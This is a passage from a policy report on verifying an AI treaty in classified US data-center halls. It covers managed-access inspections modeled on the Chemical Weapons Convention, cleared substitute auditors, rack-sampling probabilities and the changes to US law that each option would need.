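The agency could promise to use the hall only for running existing models, not for training. The technical body could then require slow links between groups of chips to hinder training (Article VII(4)). Harack and colleagues point out that verifying such hardware restrictions requires less sensitive information than checking each job in detail (page 105). But the restrictions would also slow some lawful work.

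A rival would still wonder what was behind the covers and what the chips did after the inspectors left. It might also doubt that it could get access when it had a specific suspicion. In the draft treaty, a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China (Article X(3)), so either country could veto an inspection of its own classified hall. If the council agrees, the host must grant access within 24 hours.

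### Sending substitutes

A cleared American auditor could see much more than a Chinese inspector, possibly including the job records. Suppose the auditor examined the Secret hall's records and told the inspectorate only that no training run had exceeded 10^24 operations. The United States would need to approve disclosing only that sentence, not the records behind it. The auditor would have to work for the US government, because an American on the inspectorate's staff would face the same limits as foreign colleagues.

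Beijing's only evidence would be the auditor's statement. The US government would have granted the auditor's clearance and could revoke it, and the auditor could be prosecuted for explaining the conclusion. Beijing would therefore have little reason to believe a reassuring answer that it could not test.

Article X(2) of the draft treaty contains protections that could make such an auditor more credible. It would protect people who reported violations to the treaty's institutions, ban criminal action against them and override their nondisclosure agreements. If US law gave a cleared auditor these protections, the rival would have more reason to think it would hear about a violation. The US government would understandably be reluctant, because an auditor could reveal real secrets while reporting a suspected violation that turned out to be innocent.

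Third-country inspectors would be more independent, but finding a country that both sides trusted would be difficult. The United States could share the chip count with a British inspector more easily than with a Chinese one, but for the same reason China might suspect the British inspector of helping to hide a violation. An inspector from a neutral country might satisfy China, but that country might have no security agreement with the United States. For challenge inspections, the draft treaty requires both the inspected and requesting countries to approve the inspectors, which could help them agree on individuals even if they distrusted most governments.

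Using neutral inspectors would protect US secrets from Beijing only if the treaty limited what they could report. Article X(4) of the draft would instead require the technical body to pass everything it received or generated to the United States and China, so a neutral inspector's notes on the Secret hall could reach Beijing. A treaty that used neutral inspectors would need an exception that let them keep their notes in the hall and report only an agreed result.

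### Could the auditors accepted in September 2026 do the job?

US companies have recently accepted some outside scrutiny. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors at the White House. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

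An evaluator who had spent months inside an AI company would know what a large training run looks like in the records, and might notice if someone had divided one into smaller jobs. Companies that had hosted evaluators would also have learned how to give outsiders access without letting them take model weights.

But the pledges do not give access to classified halls. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI would still need a clearance, a need-to-know and the Army's consent to enter an Army hall that a cloud provider runs. Google signed the accord, but the other three large cloud companies that serve US defense and intelligence agencies (Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) did not.

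A rival would also have good reasons to doubt them. The accord is legally unenforceable, so a company could stop cooperating without breaking the law. If a company chose and paid its own auditors, they might hesitate to report anything that would lose the company a government contract. In a classified hall, the government would also decide which auditors got clearances and what they could say. The embedded auditors in Article IX(2) of the draft treaty would instead come from the United States and China, and each country would have an obvious interest in catching the other's violations.

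The September arrangements could still supply candidates for a better system. The United States could clear 30 experienced evaluators, let the inspectorate reject any it distrusted, and have it choose two at random for each visit. This would make it harder to send someone who had agreed in advance to overlook a violation, but the US government would still control who could become a candidate.

### Would the United States accept the same from China?

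Any right to close an American hall to inspectors would presumably apply to Chinese halls too. If the United States excluded the Secret hall, China could exclude a military hall with 28,800 chips. US negotiators should therefore decide what they need to see in China before they decide what to refuse at home.

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, last revised in 2024, gives foreign inspectors no right to see secret information. It sets three levels of secrecy, as the US system does, and covers subjects including defense, science and technology, and economic and social development. An organization that wants to give state secrets to foreigners must follow separate government rules. The Central Military Commission sets the detailed secrecy rules for the armed forces. A manager at a Chinese data center would therefore be in much the same position as the American operator, unable to let inspectors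 in without state approval.

US inspectors could more readily see information that the Chinese government had not classified, although other Chinese laws on data and espionage could still restrict them. It is hard to know how much information would be unclassified. China's state secrets law covers economic and scientific matters, so China could treat some computing at a state-owned company as secret even if an American company would regard similar work as ordinary business. The law's 2024 revision also recognizes that data can become secret when combined, so Chinese officials could object to a table of chip counts for the same reason as American officials.

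The law does not rule out inspections. China already admits international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its leaders could approve access to AI halls if they wanted an agreement. But a treaty that exempted "classified facilities" without a limit would let each government decide the size of its own exemption. Allowing each country to exclude the same number of chips would be harder to abuse. A percentage limit would favor the country with more chips, since 26 percent of a larger total is more computing.

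If both countries declared their halls but barred entry, China might be able to check the American chip count better than the United States could check the Chinese one. The subtraction check depends on sales records, which do not cover smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Even the low figure is about three times the number in the campus's two classified halls. China also makes some of its own AI chips, so US inspectors would need access to its factory records.

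### Choosing for each hall on the campus

Under a treaty that banned training runs above 10^26 operations, the United States could reasonably argue for keeping inspectors out of the Top Secret hall, because its 3,600 chips would need about 321 days to reach the limit. A declared chip count, supported by sales records and a camera outside the door, might be enough to show that the hall had not grown. The Secret hall could reach the same limit in about 40 days, so a rival would have good reason to demand more than a declaration. The Army should plan to admit foreign inspectors to that hall for a limited count and use substitutes to check the job records.

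Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, neither hall is small enough to exclude. The Top Secret hall could reach the limit in just over three days and the Secret hall in less than ten hours. Cleared auditors could examine the records in both, but a rival would probably insist on some evidence from people or devices that it had helped to choose. If the agencies could not accept that, they would have to either stop training in those halls and accept slow links between the chips, or switch the chips off.

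The government should require new halls to be built on separate sites, because this costs much less than moving a hall later and keeps all the other options available. It should also record every chip delivery in a form it could show to an inspectorate, because a future declaration would be much harder to check without such records.

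## Running a managed-access inspection in a classified hall

Suppose the United States has joined an AI treaty, and the Army has agreed to let foreign inspectors count the chips in the Secret hall. The inspectors would use what arms control negotiators call managed access, which means working under agreed limits, such as covers on equipment and a fixed route. These limits protect secrets but still let inspectors answer their question.

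The most detailed model for managed access is Part X, Section C of the Verification Annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Part X governs challenge inspections, which governments have rehearsed but never carried out. Some chemical plants can also use managed-access techniques during routine inspections.

An AI treaty could not copy paragraph 48 of Part X unchanged. That paragraph lets a host protect information "not related to chemical weapons", such as the recipe for a paint, but in a classified hall the secret information can also be the evidence inspectors need. If the treaty limited training runs, the job records would be related to the treaty, and under the same rule the Army would have no right to withhold them. An AI treaty would have to let the host protect relevant secrets too, on condition that it answers the inspectors' question in some other way.

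### The site survey and the facility agreement

The work starts months before a count, when inspectors visit each declared facility under Part III of the annex to check the declaration and plan later inspections. The country and the inspectorate then conclude a facility agreement, normally within 180 days of the declaration. It specifies which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may see, which instruments they may use and how the site will store confidential material. Within those boundaries, later access is "unimpeded", even during a challenge inspection (Part X, paragraph 51).

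Before inspectors enter the Secret hall, an American team should walk the route and note everything a visitor could see or hear from it. The commercial halls next door often contain the same racks, so the Army can try its covers on a commercial rack, and the inspectors can look underneath to learn what the covers will hide.

The agreement should then specify the design of the covers, the wording of any yes-or-no questions, the method of choosing racks at random and the name of the US official who will explain refusals. The disclosure decision, the contract change, the accrediting official's consent and any export authorization should apply to the whole agreement. If each visit needed new approvals, the United States could not honor a one-day notice period.

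Data centers change faster than chemical plants, so the agreement needs a procedure for new equipment. The provider could notify the inspectorate before installing a new model of rack, and the two sides could agree on a cover for it before the next count.

### The Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program

American contractors have had government help with this kind of preparation. The Pentagon set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program in 1990 to get defense sites ready for foreign inspectors. The Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) put the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) in charge. On request, DTRA advised contractors on preparing for inspections. It also maintained trained assistance teams and analyzed what an inspection might expose. The NSA helped with information system security, which is the help a data center would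 need most.

Before contacting a company, the program's staff had to coordinate with every part of the department that funded or administered a contract at the site. This rule was useful for shared sites because if the Army and the Navy both used the Secret hall, the provider could not prepare with the Army alone, without the Navy's knowledge. With approval, the program could also advise civilian agencies and industrial sites, sometimes for a fee.

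It is unclear whether the program still operates. A standards catalogue lists the Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2018) as the current version of the instruction. This suggests that nobody has canceled it, but an instruction can remain in force after the staff who carried it out have gone. DTRA describes its work escorting chemical weapons inspectors at military sites without mentioning the program.

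Some of the same work continues. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Treaties and Agreements* (2026), headquarters staff review vulnerability assessments and managed-access procedures on request. A provider should ask DTRA what help is available, and the Army should be ready to form its own team.

### Vetting the inspectors

The Army needs to know who the inspectors might be before it learns when they will come. Under the Convention, a country can object to an inspector at any time without giving a reason, and the objection takes effect after 30 days. But once the country has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team, so it cannot use objections to delay the visit. If a country rejects so many people that the inspectorate cannot do its work, the inspectorate's head refers the matter to the Executive Council.

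A challenge inspection team may not include nationals of the requesting or inspected country. If an AI treaty copied this rule, China could request an inspection of the Secret hall but could not put a Chinese inspector on the team. It could still send an observer. The United States would control how much of the site the observer saw, but the inspectors would have to keep the observer informed of their findings, and the observer could talk to the Chinese embassy throughout. The US disclosure decision would therefore have to cover China even though no inspector would be Chinese.

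Inspectors also have diplomatic protection, which bars the host from reading their papers and lets them send coded messages to headquarters. A classified hall needs an exception, because the NISPOM does not let a foreign visitor carry classified notes away. The inspectors could leave their own papers and phones outside and write on numbered sheets that the host supplies. The sheets would stay in the hall until both sides had reviewed them.

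Secrecy agreements give the United States some further protection. Chemical inspectors sign one that covers their employment and the five years after it, and their duty not to reveal confidential information continues after that. If an inspector commits a serious breach, the head of the inspectorate can waive the inspector's immunity.

### From notice to the door

A challenge inspection under the Convention can begin with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. At an undeclared site, the host can dispute the boundary of the inspection area and has up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to provide access. In the 120 hours that can pass between notice and access, the Secret hall could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A host could finish a large training run, copy the model to a drive and delete the records before inspectors entered the hall.

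Declared sites must open faster. The host has 24 hours to bring the team to the site and three hours to brief it, so access could come 39 hours after notice. Even that delay would leave time for about 4 × 10^24 operations. An AI treaty should therefore require the provider, from the moment of notice, to stop moving equipment, keep all job logs and suspend automatic deletion.

The operator could also calculate a hash of the logs, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files, and give it to the inspectors when they arrive. The hash would reveal practically nothing about the jobs. If a cleared American auditor later examined the logs, both sides could use the hash to confirm that the files had not changed, but not that the logs were accurate when it was calculated.

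Chemical weapons inspectors monitor the exits while they wait for access. The host starts recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the team's arrival, and the inspectors take over when they reach the site. They may inspect vehicles, with limits to protect secrets, but not people leaving on foot or in their own cars. Data center inspections could not keep that exemption, because a trained model fits on a small drive that a person could carry out.

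### Covers, blank screens and shutdowns

Paragraph 48 lists seven ways to protect secrets during an inspection. The table applies them to a hall of AI chips.

| Technique | What it would do in the hall | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers | Take job schedules and network diagrams out of sight | Nothing in a chip count, but much of the evidence on training |
| Cover displays and stores | Hide status screens and spare parts | Spare chips, unless someone counts them separately |
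| Cover computers | Hide labels, drives and cables | Little if every tray of chips stays visible |
| Log off computers and turn off indicators | Blank the screens and status lights | Which chips are busy, and with what |
| Restrict an analysis to presence or absence | Reduce a measurement to yes or no | Details that might expose a faulty measurement |
| Let inspectors choose a sample at random | Expose 20 racks instead of 400 | A violation in only a few racks |
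| Admit a single inspector | Limit who could notice a secret | A colleague's check on what he saw |

Covers work well for counting. Suppose each of the 400 racks has 18 trays, with four chips in each tray. A cover with 18 openings would hide the labels, drives and cables but leave the front of every tray visible. The inspectors could count 7,200 trays without learning whose data was on them. They would still have to open some trays to confirm that each held four chips.

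Turning equipment off is more troublesome because it can destroy evidence. Logging off blanks a screen, but the job can keep running. Shutting down a computer ends the job and clears the working memory, so nobody can tell afterwards which model was loaded. The remaining evidence is on drives that the inspectors may not read. If the Army shut down the whole hall on receiving notice, the inspectors could not tell by looking whether it was protecting a lawful secret or ending a forbidden training run. If each chip drew 700 watts, a power meter outside would record a drop of about 20 megawatts. This would suggest that the chips had been busy, but would not show what they had been doing.

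If the inspectors are only doing a count, the host needs to shut down only the racks it opens. If 20 racks are off for six hours, the Army loses 8,640 chip-hours, compared with 172,800 if the whole hall is off. If the inspectors are checking a limit on training, the treaty should not allow a general shutdown until the operator has preserved the logs and given the inspectors a hash of them.

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* advises companies to use these techniques sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspect a violation. That advice cannot work for a classified hall, which will need covers at every inspection. The facility agreement should list the standard covers, so that only additional ones need explaining.

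### Counting on the escorted route

The host may brief the inspectors for up to three hours, using a scale map, and can point out what it considers sensitive. The inspectors then write a plan and, where possible, begin with the least intrusive steps. They would need a lockable room for their equipment, and on this campus that room should be in a commercial building.

Under the Convention, the inspectors choose what to examine but ask the site's staff to operate the equipment. This suits a data center, because no foreign inspector needs to touch a keyboard or pull out a tray. Escorts may accompany the team everywhere but must not delay it.

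Suppose there are two pairs of inspectors, and each pair has a government escort and a technician. At two minutes per rack, they could count the trays in all 400 racks in less than seven hours. If opening a rack took 30 minutes, they could examine 20 racks in another five hours. Both tasks would fit easily within the 84-hour limit for a challenge inspection.

A host could move surplus trays from racks the inspectors had not yet counted to racks they had already counted. To prevent this, the inspectors should put tamper-evident seals on each rack after counting it. They should also count the spare parts and have someone watch the door to the commercial halls.

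The annex also lets inspectors interview staff with a host official present, who can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the inspectors put the question in writing, and their report can note any refusal to answer. In the Secret hall, an Army official should answer questions about access limits, because the NISPOM forbids the operator to answer them.

The inspectors say what they want photographed, and the host takes the picture. Each side keeps a copy, although in a classified hall the inspectors would get theirs only after a US review.

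### Instruments that answer only yes or no

An inspector sometimes needs to check a fact that the host cannot show. Chemical inspections offer a simple precedent. The host can restrict the analysis of a sample to whether listed chemicals are present, which protects the rest of the sample's composition.

A similar instrument could check whether the hall still contains the same chips as last year. It would compare their serial numbers with a list sealed inside it and show a green light if they all matched, without showing the inspectors the numbers. But the Army would worry that the instrument was secretly recording something else, and the inspectors would worry that someone had built it to show green every time.

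Each side can reduce its own risk. Under Part III, a host may examine any instrument inspectors use and have it tested in front of the host's representatives. For the Secret hall, the two sides could agree on a design and build ten identical units. The inspectors would pick one at random for the hall and take apart several others. If the host had rigged only one unit, the inspectors would have a 10 percent chance of using it, and if it had rigged all ten, they should find the fault in the ones they opened. After the count, the Army would keep the used unit so that nothing stored in it could leave.

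The inspectors should also test the instrument on a commercial rack after replacing one of its trays. If the light is still green, the instrument does not work.

Inspectors can uncover a secret through yes-or-no questions if they may ask enough of them. With 15 questions of their choice, they could work out an exact chip count anywhere up to 32,767, because each answer can halve the remaining possibilities. The facility agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

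An instrument that could confirm that no forbidden training had taken place would be much more valuable, but it does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Researchers need a way to show, from the data passing between chips, that a cluster ran only the job its owner declared. They also need tests that detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun, and better estimates of how much power a given job should use. The checking would require small computing clusters that both sides could physically guard. For now, a treaty would have to rely on people to determine whether forbidden training had taken place.

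### What inspectors can learn without classified data

The answers below assume that the Army has agreed to confirm the number of chips but has kept the jobs, code, data and customers secret.

| Question | Can inspectors answer it without seeing classified data? |
|---|---|
| Does the hall hold the declared number of chips? | Yes, by counting trays and opening a sample |
| Has anyone opened a rack since the last visit? | Yes, if the inspectors left seals on it |
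| Are these the same chips as last year? | Yes, with seals or a trusted instrument |
| Does a cable join the hall to the commercial halls? | Mostly, by following the cables, although some routes may be secret |
| Are the links between groups of chips too slow for training? | Partly, because cables are visible but software settings are not |
| Were the chips busy last month? | Only if the Army releases the power readings |
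| What did the chips run? | No |
| Did any training run exceed 10^24 operations? | No, unless they accept a cleared auditor's answer or a future instrument |
| What can the resulting model do? | No, because someone has to test the model |

Like a declaration of size, managed access therefore suits a limit on chips much better than a limit on training.

### Reviewing what leaves

A chemical inspection ends with a meeting, which must finish within 24 hours. The inspectors give the host their preliminary findings in writing, with a list of everything they intend to take away, and both sides sign the document. In Britain, according to the UK government, officials then check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives, and no document leaves without the company's full consent.

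After a challenge inspection, the host receives a draft of the final report within 20 days. It can ask the inspectorate to withhold confidential information that is unrelated to chemical weapons, but the inspectorate decides. The Army could not leave that decision to the inspectorate for classified information, because US law requires an American official to authorize each disclosure. But if the Army could remove anything from the report, it could remove a finding that the count was wrong.

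The two sides could avoid this by agreeing on the possible findings beforehand. On the form for the Secret hall, the inspectors might be able to report that the count matched, did not match or could not be confirmed. They would also report the number of racks the host had refused to open. The United States would approve all these answers for disclosure before the first visit, and it could not change the inspectors' choice among them. It could still withhold photographs and notes.

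Inspectors can leave material they will need next year on the campus. Part III lets the inspectorate keep a sealed container at a site for photographs and plans. In a classified hall, the container could have two locks, one controlled by the inspectorate and one by the United States, so that neither could open it alone. US officials would have to review the contents before anyone closed it.

### The duty to offer another way

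Under the Convention, a host must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, although it may take measures to protect national security (Part X, paragraph 41). It may not use those measures to hide a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to offer another way to settle the inspectors' concern (paragraph 42). For example, it could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a closed room from the doorway (paragraph 50).

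Suppose the inspectors choose a rack that also contains secret encryption equipment. They could seal it at once so that nobody could change it. The Army could then uncover only the trays that hold AI chips, or have a technician remove the encryption unit before opening the rack. If neither was possible, a cleared official could open the rack and use the yes-or-no instrument. The treaty should set a deadline for these steps, perhaps 24 hours.

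The weakness of the chemical rule is that it requires only effort from the host, who can try everything reasonable and still leave the inspectors without an answer. The report on a challenge inspection must therefore assess how much access the host gave and whether it was enough for the inspectors to do their job.

In routine inspections, inspectors can record an "uncertainty" if missing records or limited access prevent them from confirming that a plant obeyed the rules. The UK government describes this outcome as very rare and high-profile, because it suggests to every other treaty party that the country is not complying. It also says that a British company could face prosecution for not allowing sufficient access. Minor errors in a declaration get milder labels. An AI inspectorate should likewise use a milder label for a mislabeled rack than for a refusal to open a rack.

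### Why five refusals can ruin a sample

In the earlier example, inspectors who opened 20 of the Secret hall's 400 racks at random had about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of 40 racks with undeclared chips. That figure comes from the chance that they choose none of the 40:

(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (341/381) ≈ 0.115

Now suppose the host may look at the list of 20 and withdraw any five racks, without replacing them or suffering any penalty. It will withdraw the racks that break the rules. The inspectors then find a violation only if their sample contained at least six of them. The chance of choosing exactly k offending racks is:

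C(40, k) × C(360, 20 − k) / C(400, 20)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Summing over k from 6 to 20 gives about 0.009, or 1 percent. The probability falls so steeply because a sample of 20 contains only two offending racks on average, and five withdrawals are usually more than enough to remove them.

| Racks the host may withdraw | Offending racks the sample must contain | Chance of finding a violation |
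|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 61% |
| 2 | 3 | 32% |
| 3 | 4 | 13% |
| 4 | 5 | 4% |
| 5 | 6 | 1% |

Letting the inspectors choose a replacement for each withdrawn rack raises the chance of detection only to about 3 percent, because the host can withdraw an offending replacement too, until it has used all five withdrawals.

The timing of the host's choice matters far more. If the host has to name its five closed racks before the draw, it can protect only five of the 40 racks in violation. The inspectors then choose 20 of the other 395 racks, 35 of which are in violation, and have about an 85 percent chance of finding one. The Army gets almost the same protection for its secrets, and the inspectors lose very little.

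Before the inspectors draw their sample, the host should name any racks it cannot open, and the treaty should limit how many it may name. After the draw, every refused rack should count as unresolved until the host has answered the inspectors' question about it in another way. If the host has not done so by the deadline, the inspectors should report that they could not confirm the count. A host then gains little by refusing to open an offending rack, because the refusal goes into the report.

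This will sometimes be unfair to an honest host with a real secret in a sampled rack, but the alternative is a sample the host can edit. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that other parties could presume it concealed a more serious one. A single refusal in a hall with a good record probably does not justify that presumption, but three refusals on every visit might.

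The limit on closed racks should depend on what the treaty prohibits. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, a side could safely exclude about 128 chips. Five racks hold 360 chips, or 72 each, so that limit would allow only one closed rack.

Sampling is also weak against small violations. If only four racks were in violation, a sample of 20 would have about a 19 percent chance of including at least one of them, even without refusals. Four visits with fresh samples would raise this to about 56 percent, provided the host did not change the four racks between visits.

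### How inspections go wrong

Failures during an inspection can come from cheating or bad preparation, and the two can look alike at first. Both sides should log times, refusals and broken seals so that they can compare visits.

| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The host delays entry to move equipment | A long gap between arrival and access, unusual traffic at the exits, or chip totals that change in the neighboring halls |
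| The host moves trays during the count | Broken seals, or a second count of a finished aisle that gives a different total |
| Covers hide too much | Inspectors cannot count the trays, or the host adds covers that the agreement does not list |
| The host influences the sample | The chosen racks cluster near the door, or the host knew the list before the draw |
| The host uses refusals to edit the sample | Refusals come after the draw and reappear on each visit |
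| Someone has rigged the instrument | It shows green for the test rack with the wrong tray |
| Inspectors collect intelligence | They ask about customers or missions, or take notes that the count does not require |
| An inspector sees a secret by accident | The escort stops the visit, and the provider begins a security inquiry |
| Classified material leaves | The inspectors' papers do not match the signed list, or a numbered sheet is missing |
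| The review removes the result | The inspectors leave without one of the agreed findings |

A forbidden training run on declared chips would produce none of these signs, because the evidence would be in records the inspectors had agreed not to read.

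## The changes in US law that each option needs

Officials would have to change US rules in up to nine places before foreign inspectors could count the chips in the Secret hall under a facility agreement. The table applies existing law to an agreement that nobody has written yet. In the last column, "declare" means reporting a hall's size but barring entry, "separate" means moving classified work to another site, "admit" means letting foreign inspectors in under limits, and "substitute" means sending cleared American auditors or third-country inspectors.

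| Instrument | What must change | Who can change it, and how | Options that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement itself | Set any limit on excluded chips, the declarations, the access rights and the duty to explain refusals | The President negotiates it; then two-thirds of the senators present approve it, or both houses pass a law | All five |
| Implementing statute | Provide warrants, penalties, compensation and protection for people who comply | Congress passes it and the President signs it | Admit and substitute; in the commercial halls, all five |
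| Executive order | Name a lead agency and direct the others to cooperate | The President signs it | All five |
| Disclosure policy | Give standing approval for agreed facts to go to named recipients | The Secretary of Defense with other departments for military information; the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence | Declare, admit and substitute, unless the agency declassifies the facts |
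| NISPOM | Let providers explain limits, and exempt approved interviews from suspicious-contact reports | The Defense Department, with the other oversight agencies, by a published rule | Admit, and substitute if the inspectors are foreign |
| Intelligence directives | Create a standard visit that every agency in the hall accepts in advance | The Director of National Intelligence, by directive; accrediting officials then apply it to each room | The same two, in the Top Secret hall |
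| Export rules | Add an exception for the inspectorate | The Commerce and State Departments, by published rules | Any option under which foreign inspectors would learn controlled technology |
| Procurement clauses | Require notice of large chip installations and a plan for access | The officials who write federal purchasing rules, normally after public comment | All five, because even an exclusion needs notice |
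| Existing cloud contracts | Specify what the provider may disclose, and pay for disruption | The contracting officer and the provider, usually by signing a modification | Declare, separate, admit and substitute |

### What a President could do without Congress

The President could probably arrange a single trial count in the Secret hall without Congress, through a written disclosure decision, a contract change and the provider's consent. The President could also rewrite the executive orders on classified information and tell the departments to amend the NISPOM, the intelligence directives and the export rules.

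Forcing an unwilling provider to open its commercial data halls takes a warrant, and only Congress can create the procedure for one. Congress would also have to pass a statute to create new crimes, establish a right to sue the government over leaked trade secrets, protect whistleblowers who break nondisclosure agreements, or change the Atomic Energy Act's rules on nuclear weapons data. Forcing a provider to move its chips to another site would probably require a statute too. Scher and colleagues suggest doing this through the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

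A President might prefer a non-binding accord because he can make one without a vote. The State Department must still send Congress the text of significant non-binding instruments every month, along with the legal authority for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). But the law exempts instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. An accord on classified halls might well qualify for that exemption, so Congress could learn of it late or not at all. Congress can require a President to submit a particular accord for review. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* notes that it did so with President Obama's Iran nuclear agreement, whether or not the agreement was binding.

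### Treaty or statute: 22 USC 2573(b)

In US law, a treaty is an agreement that the President ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present approve it. The President can also make binding executive agreements, using authority from an earlier treaty, a statute or the Constitution. Treaties have made up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the World War II era, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023).

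A special rule for arms control, 22 U.S.C. § 2573(b), forbids any action under an Act of Congress that would oblige the United States to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in "a militarily significant manner", unless it is taken through a treaty or Congress authorizes it in further legislation. The original 1961 version covered any such reduction or limit, and Congress added the requirement of military significance in 1994.

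An agreement that only let inspectors count chips would probably fall outside the section, because counting chips doesn't limit their use. An agreement that capped training could fall within it. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, a training run that used the whole Secret hall would reach the cap in about ten hours, and the Army would have to stop it. If the Army wanted the resulting model for planning operations or guiding weapons, Congress could reasonably call the cap a significant limit on the Armed Forces. A cap that applied only to commercial companies would be easier to defend as outside the section, although the military buys many of its models from those companies.

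Another argument is that the section does not bind a President who acts alone, because it restricts action "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act", and a President relying only on the Constitution would not be acting under an Act. That reading is risky. The Office of Legal Counsel (1996), the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, did not decide how far a President could change treaty obligations without Congress, but it observed that a power to end such obligations would not imply a power to add to them.

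If a President does go to Congress, he can seek approval from either the Senate alone or both houses, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of section 2573(b). The office's main precedent was SALT I, the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons, which President Nixon submitted to both houses and Congress approved by an ordinary law. The office also acknowledged the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe's contrary view that the Constitution's treaty procedure is exclusive. A State Department lawyer noted in 1988 that all but one of the significant arms control agreements of the preceding decades had gone to the Senate as treaties, so senators may expect the same for an AI agreement.

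An agreement would be easier to approve by statute than as a treaty, because a statute needs fewer votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If they all supported an agreement, a treaty would need 11 Republican votes with every senator voting. An ordinary bill would need four, because it takes 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and it would also need a majority in the House. An AI agreement would require an implementing statute anyway, so one bill could approve the agreement and create the warrants and penalties. This would avoid the risk that the Senate approves a treaty but Congress fails to pass the law needed to carry it out.

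A treaty would not be much harder for a later Congress to override. The Office of Legal Counsel explains that a later statute can take precedence over a treaty in US courts, although the United States still owes the treaty obligation to the other country.

The facility agreements should not each need a vote. In the 1950s, the Supreme Court upheld an executive agreement on criminal jurisdiction over US troops in Japan, partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Senate knew about the planned agreement beforehand, and that the result might have been different otherwise. Negotiators should therefore show Congress a model facility agreement for a classified hall before the vote. For later changes, such as a new definition of an AI chip, Congress could use a "report-and-wait" law, under which the President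 reports an agreement and waits a set period before it takes effect (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

### Entry, and the agency in charge

The statute's entry provision would let officials take inspectors into any hall the agreement covers. The officials would first ask the provider for consent. If the provider refused, a judge would issue a warrant if the officials proved that the hall was on the agreed list, that the inspectorate had chosen it by a neutral method and that the visit would follow the facility agreement. The officials would still need a disclosure decision for anything classified.

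Another treaty party could object that requiring a warrant might let a judge delay an inspection the United States had promised. Congress could reduce the delay by requiring a judge to be on call and to rule within 12 hours. A ruling on a routine count should not take much longer than that, because the government would not have to present secret evidence. Dropping the warrant requirement would be worse, since a provider could challenge the search under the Fourth Amendment and delay inspections for months.

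The president can choose the lead agency by executive order. For chemical weapons, President Clinton had the State Department lead and coordinate with Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy. Commerce wrote the rules for companies and obtained the warrants, according to the text in the U.S. Code. President Bush's 2008 order on nuclear inspections named no overall lead and left each agency to write its own rules. Clinton's arrangement suits a cloud campus better, because one visit could involve the Army, several intelligence agencies and a commercial landlord.

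The Army would worry that diplomats could give away its secrets to keep an inspection on schedule. The order should therefore leave each disclosure decision with the agency that owns the information. The lead agency could demand an answer within 24 hours and take a disagreement to the President.

### Refusing access, and explaining why

The chemical weapons statute lets the President refuse an inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security. An AI statute should set a stricter test. It should let the President, or one senior official he names, close only a specified area or record, for a specified time, and only after finding in writing that access would cause damage he could describe. He would also have to find that inspectors could not answer their question with sensitive items covered, through a substitute inspector, or with an instrument that gives only a yes-or-no result. He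 could not use the power to hide a violation, and he would have to send every refusal, with its reasons, to the congressional intelligence committees within a week. A judge cleared to see the file could check that the President or official had made these findings, but could not decide whether the secret was worth protecting.

A President might object that Congress cannot set conditions on national security information because the Constitution already gives him control of it. The provision would require him to keep a record, but not to disclose anything. Under the agreement, the inspectors' question would remain unresolved until he offered another answer. If he ignored the conditions, the information would stay secret, but the committees would know that he had broken the law.

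The NISPOM would need a matching change, because it currently forbids the operator to tell a foreign visitor what limits apply. A new paragraph could allow a provider to tell a treaty inspector that a limit exists, give one of the reasons the agency had approved and describe the alternative on offer. Security officers would rightly object that a list of reasons can reveal where the secrets are. The agency could reduce this risk by approving only a few phrases, such as "security equipment" and "another customer's data", and using them at every site, so that each explanation would tell the inspector very little.

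### Protection for providers who comply

Operators need to know that they will not lose their jobs or go to prison for following instructions. The statute should protect any company or employee who follows an authorized official's written instruction to admit inspectors, show them something or keep them out. The protection would cover prosecution, contract penalties, export penalties and the loss of a clearance. An approved inspection would not count as foreign influence over the company.

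The protection should cover only what the operator is instructed to show, because people who cannot be punished may become careless. If the instruction covers 400 racks and the operator also shows the inspector the job records, she is not protected for showing the records.

Providers will also want payment. Under the US chemical weapons law, a company must give a year's notice before it sues over property taken during an inspection, and the government spends that year seeking redress through diplomacy. That wait is reasonable when a trade secret has been stolen, but it is too long for a shutdown bill. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, opening 20 racks for six hours would cost about $26,000, and shutting the whole Secret hall for the same time would cost about $518,000. A fixed rate in the contract would settle such claims without a lawsuit.

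### An export exception for the inspectorate

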